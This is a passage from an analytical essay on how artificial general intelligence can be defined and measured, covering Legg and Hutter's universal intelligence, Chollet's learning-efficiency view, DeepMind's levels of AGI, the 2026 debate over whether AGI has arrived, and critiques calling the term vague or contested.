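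The measure puts some simple agents in a plausible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. It generally scores higher still if it remembers earlier steps and looks further ahead. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would fall on this scale. Because much of the human brain is specialised for handling human senses, they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs.

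### How the reference machine changes the score

A toy case with two environments shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the shortest program for environment 1 is one bit long and the shortest for environment 2 is two bits long, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.25. Agent A expects rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, and agent B expects 0.4 and 0.9.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.25 | Score with weights 0.25 and 0.5 |
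|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.55 |

Agent A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5 and agent B scores 0.425, so A wins. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. On another reference machine, environment 2 might have the shorter program. The weights would then swap, and B would win by 0.55 to 0.325 without any change in either agent.

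Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine changes each environment's complexity by no more than the length of that program. They expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. However, even a ten-bit difference in complexity changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

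Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of agents. For any agent that always makes the same first move, there is an environment that gives no reward after that move and the maximum reward forever after any other. Some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, so on that machine the agent scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. This can happen even to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score on its own reference machine.

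Conversely, for any policy that a program can follow, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as desired. This machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no reward once the agent departs from it.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how short a program they need to imitate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. Requiring a short translation to some ordinary machine only moves the problem to choosing that machine, and it might not exclude the distorted machines. A distorted machine that gives ordinary environments about a thousandth of the total weight can imitate the ordinary machine with only ten extra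 bits.

The same problem affects AIXI's own behaviour, because AIXI uses these weights as its initial beliefs. If it starts out nearly certain that any departure from a routine will be disastrous, it never tries one and so never learns otherwise. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), exploration methods such as Thompson sampling can alleviate this. In Thompson sampling, an agent acts for a time on one randomly chosen hypothesis. Adding exploration improves the agent, but its score still depends on the reference machine.

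Once someone has chosen the reference machine, universal intelligence is an exact and consistent concept. Like a consumer price index, it depends on weights. Statisticians can base the index's weights on what households buy, but no comparable fact determines how much each possible environment should count towards intelligence in general. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, suggest measuring complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia, so that environments that are easy to describe to someone who knows Wikipedia would count more. This would bring the measure closer to human concerns, but it would give up the aim of a standard that favours no species.

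### A definition that nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every input. Suppose a program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings of zeros and ones until it found one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. If this second program were 10,000 bits long, it would have printed a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Researchers can show that a string's complexity is no greater than a certain length by finding a program of that length that prints it, but in general they cannot rule out a shorter one.

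Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity that a program could exploit, although no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random. If they had defined randomness as passing certain tests, someone could have designed a regular sequence to pass them. Similarly, a practical intelligence test could use a sample of environments and a computable substitute for complexity. One candidate is Levin's Kt, which accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. The earlier C-Test used Kt to grade sequence puzzles and gave sensible results when people took it, but it only asked them to find patterns, not to act in an environment that responds.

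An agent can do well in many environments even if nobody can work out its exact score, so an uncomputable score does not imply that intelligence is uncomputable.

The formula also leaves out the computing resources an agent needs. AIXI gets the top score on its own reference machine, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter left out efficiency on purpose, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person merely because its brain was smaller. They likewise argue that it does not matter if a machine looks up every response in an impossibly large table, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. The formula does not distinguish an agent that works out what to do from one whose designers built in the answers.

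### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that this last distinction is essential. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that would also serve for many other tasks. High skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in people. It is much weaker evidence in machines, because their designers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task, as with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice.

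Chollet gives the example of a program that stores past situations with good responses to them and, in a new situation, uses the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, such a program could master any video game, but it would fail in situations unlike its data. A real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, yet it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days.

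Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills over some range of tasks. In outline, his formula divides how far a system had to go beyond what it already knew by the knowledge it started with and the experience it used. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10,000. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent. The comparison would change if the faster learner's designers had given it a strategy guide. Tasks should be new to the developers as well as to the system, since otherwise the developers may have solved the problem themselves.

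Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Recognising cats in new photographs after seeing many labelled ones is local generalisation. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is broad generalisation. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation over the range of tasks in human experience, and admits that this is "general" only in a limited sense. He compares generality to physical fitness. A fit person can climb a mountain or take up basketball, neither of which shaped human evolution, but cannot survive on the surface of Venus.

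This restriction makes the scope much more definite than "all computable environments", although someone still has to choose and weight the tasks. The formula is still hard to apply because it measures knowledge and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general. Chollet designed the first of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests as a practical approximation. It is also hard to tell which tasks are new to a large language model, because its training data cover so much.

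*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. A machine that learned very slowly might eventually acquire every skill that people use at work. It would then be an AGI in the usual sense, even though it would score low on intelligence as Chollet defines it. His definition is therefore better suited to predicting how a system will handle new tasks than to deciding whether it can already do human work.

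### Levels of performance and generality

Definitions based on human abilities avoid most of the mathematics. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) classify systems by depth, meaning how well they perform compared with people, and by breadth, meaning the range of tasks on which they reach that standard. The group worked mainly at Google DeepMind and included Legg. Their definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally. A general system covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A robot body would make a system more general but is not required.

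| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people |

Each level can apply to a narrow or a general system. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. In this scheme, the chatbots of 2023 count as "Emerging AGI". According to Aguilera Briones, most earlier uses of the term AGI match the "Competent AGI" level.

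This replaces a single yes-or-no question with several easier ones, and people who disagree about what AGI means might still agree on a system's percentile. But the result depends on which tasks the assessor includes and how many a system may fail. For example, a system at the 95th percentile on 80% of tasks and at the 20th on the rest would rate as expert if "most tasks" is enough, but below competent if every task counts.

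Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes a finer scale of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues allow only two values, narrow and general, and they replace these with five levels based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. This helps classify systems of intermediate breadth, but does not determine which tasks count. Google DeepMind's later paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) acknowledges that existing efforts neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare systems reliably with people. It proposes a list of human cognitive abilities to test.

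Any scheme of levels is also awkward for systems whose strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, and reject the idea that it progresses along a single line. Averaging a system's scores across tasks hides this unevenness, while using its lowest score can make a very capable system look weak because of one failing.

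### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Their fields are philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego writes that they look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with more than superficial competence in each.

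Much of their case consists of removing requirements that individual people would fail. Nobody knows everything or can do every kind of cognitive work, so neither perfection nor universal mastery can be necessary. An intelligent system need not work as the human brain does, and it need not surpass people. They then set out three increasingly demanding kinds of evidence:

- At the level of the Turing test, a system can hold an adequate conversation.
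- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads and solves problems of doctoral standard in several fields.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and his co-authors held that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that few people ever reach the third. They thought it unfair to ask more of machines, since people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

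They answer other objections in the same way. Language models state falsehoods confidently, but people also have false memories and biases. Models lack bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Models mostly act only when given a task, but the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked, and people would call it intelligent if it answered every question correctly.

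### Vague concepts with clear cases

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, quotes Chen and his co-authors as admitting that any exact threshold for general intelligence is "inevitably arbitrary". They argue that people can still recognise clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

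The lack of a sharp boundary does not show that AGI means nothing. The word "bald" is vague, since no particular number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, yet some people are plainly bald and others plainly are not. A contradictory concept such as "square circle" is different, because nothing can fall under it.

The argument does less to show that current systems qualify. Baldness varies mainly along one scale, so anyone with less hair than a plainly bald person is also bald. But people differ from calculators in many ways, such as their ability to talk about almost anything, learn new skills, set their own goals and act in the physical world. A language model resembles people in only some of these ways, and comparing people with calculators doesn't show which ones matter. More evidence about what a model can do may not settle this. Aguilera Briones notes that when researchers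 reported "sparks" of AGI in a language model in 2023, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

The starting assumption that people have general intelligence is also open to dispute. Chen and his co-authors take it for granted and set aside the view that nothing has general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the *Daily Nous* post, thinks this is the crucial step and doubts that Turing would have taken it. Turing showed that a computer can be universal in a precise sense, but that does not mean human intelligence is universal too.

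### Replies to the claim

Some critics think that Chen and his co-authors change the standard as they go. The philosopher Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, points out that their definition refers to what humans can do, yet they accuse people who think intelligence requires a body of being biased towards humans. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, a disembodied mind might be highly intelligent and still fail the definition. Chen and his co-authors could reply that controlling movement is not cognitive, or that "almost all" tasks allows for this exception, but then whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends on which tasks they exclude. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the article, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and considers the question itself a bigger problem than their answer.

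A deeper disagreement is over what behaviour can show. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, thinks the case takes functionalism for granted. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role in producing behaviour and other mental states, whatever the system is made of. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. He accepts that people judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, but says they do so knowing that other people are like themselves. Similarly, a shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been making convincing imitations.

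Chollet's point about chess supports Maudlin here, because the same performance can be good evidence of general ability in a person and poor evidence in a machine. But it is a better reason to test machines more closely, especially on unfamiliar tasks, than to refuse to credit them with intelligence. The look-up table shows that good behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, but it does not show that language models work like look-up tables.

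Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, points to a different asymmetry, which is that nobody fully understands how the human mind works, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. He would accept AGI only if a system's behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain. But every computer's behaviour follows from its program and inputs, so no computer could meet this condition, although Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. By the same standard, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it solves a new problem correctly.

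In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of another reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that good results on standard tests do not show flexibility or reliability in unfamiliar conditions. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This is a difference in performance, since knowing when to withhold judgement matters in most kinds of work.

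Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that the claim weakens the original meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as part of that meaning. That definition does require far more breadth than any set of standard tests. But it covers only performance, so it does not support the critics' further argument that behaviour is insufficient without the right underlying process. They also play down language models' proofs of open problems as mostly recombining known techniques, and note that some of the problems were obscure. AI systems have since proved statements that specialists had tried for decades to settle, so obscurity no longer explains their success. Success in mathematics alone, however, does not establish breadth.

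Chen and his co-authors consider the objection that language models need far more data than children. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good as one who took a year. The two have equal skill, but because they learned at different speeds, they may differ greatly in intelligence by Chollet's definition. The faster learner would probably be the better choice for a job that nobody had done before.

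### Defining intelligence and modelling it

A definition of intelligence states what a system must achieve, while a model would reproduce how some system achieves it. Legg and Hutter's formula can score any rule for choosing actions, even one that no program can follow. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore accept the formula and still deny that a machine will ever score as high as a person.

The formula does rule out one form of that denial. Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent, computable or not, some program scores as close to it as desired. Total reward is limited, so what happens after enough steps barely affects the score. A finite table can store the agent's action for every possible history up to that point, and a program can follow the table. If a person scored 0.6, some program would score at least 0.599, even if Penrose were right that human thought is uncomputable. Legg and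 Hutter had suggested that if people outscored every feasible machine, this would prove that something in them was uncomputable. That does not follow, because a program too large to build could still match them.

Like the table of all possible conversations, this table is no help in practice. Landgrebe and Smith now argue that nobody will obtain a suitable model of a world that keeps changing. The definition still covers difficult environments of this kind, since the set E includes non-ergodic environments and ones whose behaviour never settles down, as long as some program can calculate their probabilities. But defining success in such environments provides no practical way to achieve it, and AIXI, the closest thing to a general recipe, is uncomputable.

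Definitions based on human abilities bear more directly on Landgrebe and Smith's claim, because Landgrebe and Smith also define AGI by comparison with people. A system that clearly reached the "Competent AGI" level and met their criteria for conversation would refute their claim, and this test would not require agreement on a reference machine.

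## The case that AGI names nothing definite

Some critics think that every definition of AGI describes either something that cannot exist or something that is not general. Others accept that people can define AGI as they like, but object to what the term's vagueness lets companies and researchers do.

### No free lunch

The most mathematical version of the case uses the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose a program has studied some examples of a yes-or-no question and must now answer two unseen cases. The right answers could form four patterns. The table shows how many answers two simple programs would each get right under each pattern.

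| Right answers | Program that answers yes, yes | Program that answers yes, no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| No, yes | 1 | 0 |
| No, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four patterns are equally likely, each program gets one answer out of two right on average. So does any other program, including one that always goes against the evidence in its examples. The same holds for any number of unseen cases, so no way of learning beats another on average over all possible problems.

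Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses it against defining AGI as the capacity to learn any task from data. On this view, a learner that does well on some problems must do badly on others, so no learner can be general.

The usual reply to the theorem is that patterns in the world are not all equally likely. If they were, a thousand sunrises would give no reason to expect another. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so the theorem limits people as much as machines and cannot show that either has a generality the other lacks.

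Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this reply precise. Data drawn uniformly at random almost never contain a regularity that a program could exploit. Among binary strings of any given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Real data are far more compressible. The group also tested whether a learner designed for one subject can exploit the regularities of another. They rearranged tables of data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks learned real patterns, although the data had no spatial structure. GPT-3 strongly favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, and even untrained networks of the same design favoured the simple ones.

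These results remove the theorem as an objection to AGI in the ordinary sense, because one learner with a preference for simple patterns can do well on many of the problems that arise in practice. They do not establish that this preference is enough for the whole range of human work. They also do not resolve Landgrebe and Smith's worry about distribution shift, since a world full of regularities can still change.

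Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy cannot cover unlimited tasks. This assumes that every task needs its own share of that energy, but a child who learns long addition has one method that works for infinitely many sums. How thinly a general system must spread its resources therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common.

### AGI as a relation

If a learner can be general only over the problems that tend to arise, a definition of AGI has to specify those problems. Majumdar builds this into the definition. A system is never simply an AGI. It is an AGI relative to four things, which Majumdar writes as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B):

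- A is the system, or agent.
- T is a family of tasks.
- μ is a probability distribution over those tasks, which determines how often each one comes up.
- Π is the standard for measuring performance.
- B is a budget of resources such as computing power, memory, time and practice.

The agent must then meet nine requirements. It must succeed across the range of tasks, learn new ones quickly, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills and withstand specified disturbances. It must also pursue high-level goals, gain from using tools, judge its own chances of success accurately and obey constraints. The requirement of breadth, for example, is

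Pr[Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is a task drawn from μ, θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks that the agent may fail.

The same office assistant can meet the definition under one distribution of tasks and fail it under another. Suppose it passes 99% of email tasks and 60% of spreadsheet tasks, and the definition requires it to pass 85% overall. If 70% of the tasks are email and the rest are spreadsheets, it passes 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 87%, and meets the requirement. If 70% are spreadsheets and the rest are email, it passes about 72% and does not.

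Majumdar concludes that calling a system an AGI without specifying these four things is an undefined claim rather than a false one, and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" for the same reason.

That conclusion is too strong for ordinary uses of the term. Many useful words are relative in this way. Whether someone is fit for work depends on the work, but a doctor can say that a patient is fit without listing every task, because the context makes clear which job is meant. People who talk about AGI usually mean the cognitive work that humans do, to about the standard humans reach. Borderline cases remain undecided, but the term still has meaning in clear ones. A definition that requires success at *every* task in a family does not need a distribution. Majumdar accepts that such a definition is well formed, but rejects it because adding one very hard task could change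 whether a system qualifies.

Forecasters can also state what they mean. In an expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. In the same survey, full automation of labour reached even odds only in 2116. Both forecasts predate much of the recent progress in AI. The 69-year gap between such similar outcomes supports Majumdar's demand for exact wording, though it may also mean that the experts' forecasts were inconsistent.

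### Whether AGI is fragile or impossible to certify

Majumdar also tries to prove that an agent can lose its status as an AGI through "arbitrarily small" changes in its tasks. The proof takes a task that the agent fails and mixes it into the distribution:

μ′ = (1 − η)μ + η × (the failed task).

The agent now fails at least a share η of its tasks. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and η is 10%, the agent no longer qualifies.

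The proof works only when η is larger than the tolerated failure rate, so it does not cover arbitrarily small changes. For example, an agent that fails 2% of its tasks stays within a 5% limit after any change that moves no more than 3% of the probability. Only an agent right at the limit can lose its status through a tiny change, as with any pass mark. Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. It implies that an agent stops being robust if a permitted disturbance harms any share of its tasks, however small, but this follows only if the definition of robustness tolerates no failures.

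Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Rice published in 1953, to argue that no program can certify AGI. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. Rice proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. Majumdar infers that no method can determine for every agent whether it is an AGI, and that an AI system therefore cannot certify itself or an improved successor.

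Rice's theorem also applies to the property of sorting lists correctly, yet programmers routinely prove that particular sorting programs work. A method that fails on some programs can still succeed on the one being checked. Evaluators can also use statistics. If an agent passes all of 300 randomly drawn tasks, its failure rate is very probably below 1%, since an agent with a higher rate would do this less than 5% of the time. The test's value depends on the choice of tasks, but it does not require solving an undecidable problem. Majumdar accepts that an AI system trying to improve itself could likewise test a new version and keep it if it did better.

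Rice's theorem also probably doesn't apply to Majumdar's definition. The theorem depends on programs being able to run forever, but an agent with a fixed time budget has to stop. If the number of tasks is finite, a certifier could in principle run the agent on all of them and calculate the result.

The relational definition is the part of Majumdar's case that holds up. People who disagree about AGI can use it to find out whether they disagree about a system's abilities or about which tasks count.

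### Humans as specialists

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects to filling in the relational definition with human beings, as many people would, because he thinks humans are not general either. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The phrase is supposed to mean human-level intelligence, but LeCun considers human intelligence highly specialised and its apparent generality an illusion. His example was chess, which people play worse than computers because they cannot hold enough possible lines of play in memory. He also pointed out that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

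Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 at all, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

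The appeal to Turing machines does not establish much. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine and can run any algorithm someone gives it, but that does not enable it to learn.

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answer Hassabis by pointing out that people can represent only a minute fraction of all possible functions. This is true but has little bearing on generality. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in 2²⁰, or about a million, ways, so there are 2 to the power of about a million different rules for giving a yes-or-no answer based on those facts. Almost all of these rules are patternless lists of about a million answers, which nobody has any use for learning.

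Hassabis's point about inventions is better evidence than the chess example. Evolution did not select people for designing aircraft, so human abilities extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them. The chess example concerns how well people do one thing, not how many things they can do. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, plays worse than programs that can only play chess.

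Even if LeCun is right that human intelligence is specialised, AGI would be a misleading name for human-level AI, not a meaningless one. Patients understand the title "general practitioner" even though no general practitioner can treat every illness.

LeCun and Hassabis agreed more about the state of the technology than about the term "AGI". Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both said the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI.

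### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want a replacement for AGI that avoids these problems. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable. In their view, universal intelligence is not feasible, and definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because they treat specialised abilities as general. They reject OpenAI's definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because assessors would have to keep adding new tasks to the test.

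Their own proposal, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. An SAI does not have to be good at everything at once, and they expect the best results from specialised systems. They argue, for example, that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each, which researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins alone.

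They concede that a single system might match the specialists if it became specialised internally. Some large models already send each input to a suitable part of the network. To a user, such a model would be one general system. The history of machine learning also gives some support to generalists. Goldblum and colleagues point out that engineers once used different methods for images, language and tables, and now use the same kind of neural network, the transformer, for all of them. This is weaker evidence than a single trained system that did everything would be, because engineers can train a separate transformer for each task.

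SAI does not clearly meet its own criteria. Goldfeder and colleagues first describe it as exceeding humans at anything important that humans do, but their formal definition covers any task humans can do. They also leave "utility" undefined, so assessors would have to decide which tasks outside the human range count. Measuring learning speed does not remove the problem, because a system may learn some tasks quickly and others slowly. Choosing and weighting tasks is therefore as much a problem for SAI as it was for AGI.

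SAI is also at least as ambitious as AGI. A system that could learn to outdo people at everything they do would satisfy most definitions of AGI once it had done the learning. The proposal therefore changes the goal of research less than its emphasis, which moves from what a system can already do to how fast it can learn.

LeCun sometimes uses a stricter test. In a LinkedIn post quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he wrote that real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, and that current language models therefore lack it. People can test that claim about the models whether or not they think "general intelligence" is a good phrase.

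### An essentially contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested" concepts, such as art and democracy. People who understand these words well still disagree about where they apply. Calling a country a democracy both describes and praises it, so a dispute about the word is partly a dispute about what deserves praise.

Aguilera Briones argues that AGI resembles these concepts in several ways. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, it has many components that people can weigh differently, and new cases can change how people use it. The rival parties also know that others dispute the term and take advantage of this. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets another of Gallie's conditions, which is that the rivals all recognise the same original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but while Chen and his co-authors treat people as the clearest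 case of general intelligence, LeCun denies that people have it.

If the comparison is right, more evidence about what machines can do will not settle whether they are AGI. Aguilera Briones observes that the leading definitions measure different quantities. One measures how well a system performs, another compares its profile of abilities with that of an educated adult, and a third measures how efficiently it learns. Two people could agree on a system's results on all three measures and still disagree about which one matters.

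A concept can still be meaningful when people disagree about its definition. Political scientists disagree about what democracy requires, but they can establish whether a country's voters are able to remove its government. Similarly, researchers can measure a system's performance and its speed of learning separately, and report both without deciding which should be called AGI.

Sometimes, however, an institution needs a single answer. A declaration that AGI has arrived could raise a company's market value or trigger regulation. Aguilera Briones therefore proposes that public bodies examine who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who decides whether a system meets it and who may change it. A company that stands to gain from a definition may still write a good one, just as a manufacturer may write a sound safety standard, but the definition needs independent checking.

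OpenAI's public definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI also signed an agreement with Microsoft under which it would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet one definition without the other, since a very popular but narrow product might make $100 billion in profits.

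### AGI as a goal for research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the AI field should stop using AGI as its guiding goal. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and say that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- *Illusion of consensus:* researchers use the same word and assume that they share a goal.
- *Supercharging bad science:* a vague concept makes claims hard to refute, because almost any result can seem to support them.
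- *Presuming value-neutrality:* people treat the choice of which abilities matter as purely technical.
- *Goal lottery:* money, fashion or luck determines which goals researchers pursue. Competing for the top score on a popular benchmark can advance a career without producing a useful system.
- *Generality debt:* developers call a system general and so put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
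- *Normalised exclusion:* a few companies with enormous computing resources set goals that affect everyone, with little input from other disciplines or the public.

They recommend pursuing a variety of specific goals instead of one, and giving people outside the field a larger role in choosing them. A hospital can check whether new software finds more tumours in scans without raising more false alarms, but a laboratory that wants to build AGI may not be able to tell whether it has succeeded.

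Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should improve the definition of AGI instead of abandoning it. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating several disagreements that people had conflated, and admit that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they think people value AGI as a goal because they expect it to unify the field, and that this conflicts with having many specific goals. They also doubt that careful definitions can remove the term's utopian and catastrophic associations.

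Blili-Hamelin and colleagues rely mostly on examples. They acknowledge that bad benchmarks and exclusion exist throughout AI research, but they do not compare projects that aim at AGI with similar projects that do not. A commitment to AGI need not crowd out specific goals, since DeepMind has long pursued AGI and also developed AlphaFold. If the field wants an overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That may be a better aim, but people disagree about what benefits humans at least as much as they disagree about AGI.

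*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines how vagueness helps to attract money. Ordinary hype is a promise of quick results, and it fades if they do not appear. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can show that it has failed. A company that promises a new kind of insulin will eventually have to show that it works, whereas one that promises AGI can change what it means by the term. Belsunces Gonçalves connects this to venture capital, whose investors make money from ventures with uncertain but potentially enormous returns.

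This theoretical analysis of statements by prominent advocates of AGI does not measure how much investment depends on the term's vagueness. Some of the promises are also more definite than the analysis suggests. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in December 2025 that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. The forecast gives a date, although "many" is vague. Hype is in any case poor evidence about whether a technology is possible. The internet changed commerce even though investors in the 1990s had wildly inflated expectations of internet companies.

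### Whether AGI can be both meaningless and impossible

Belsunces Gonçalves says AGI lacks both a clear definition and technical feasibility, and cites Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 paper on the second point. The two criticisms are compatible if the second means only that nobody has shown how to build AGI, but they conflict if it means that Landgrebe and Smith have proved AGI impossible, because proving something impossible requires a clear definition of it.

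LeCun's remarks raise the same difficulty. On the podcast where he said that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, he also called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". The two claims are consistent if he means that these people expect human-level AI and will be disappointed. But then "AGI", as they use it, has a meaning that he understands well enough to reject their forecast.

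Critics can combine the two charges in other ways. A self-contradictory concept, such as "square circle", is definite enough for us to prove that nothing fits it. A critic can also go through the possible meanings one at a time, as Majumdar does with the idea of a universal problem solver. If "any problem" includes undecidable ones, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop, no machine can solve them all. If it excludes them, the meaning of the claim depends on which problems are included. This kind of argument has to address every reasonable meaning, including human-level ability, which is the one most people have in mind.

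Landgrebe and Smith rely on that meaning, since their AGI has to cope with the human world about as well as people do. In Majumdar's terms, the tasks are those of human life, in the proportions people encounter them, and the standard is human performance. Landgrebe and Smith set no limit on resources because they claim no amount would be enough.

This definition has an advantage that they do not mention. They argue that the human world keeps changing in ways that no fixed distribution can describe. If so, nobody could specify a lasting μ for human life, and a definition that required one would have no settled application. Comparing machines with humans avoids this problem, because assessors can give both the same new situations at the same time. The phrase "about as well" is still vague. That matters little for an argument that machines will always rank below crows, but it matters more for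 anyone trying to refute the argument, who would have to show that a machine had come close enough to human performance.

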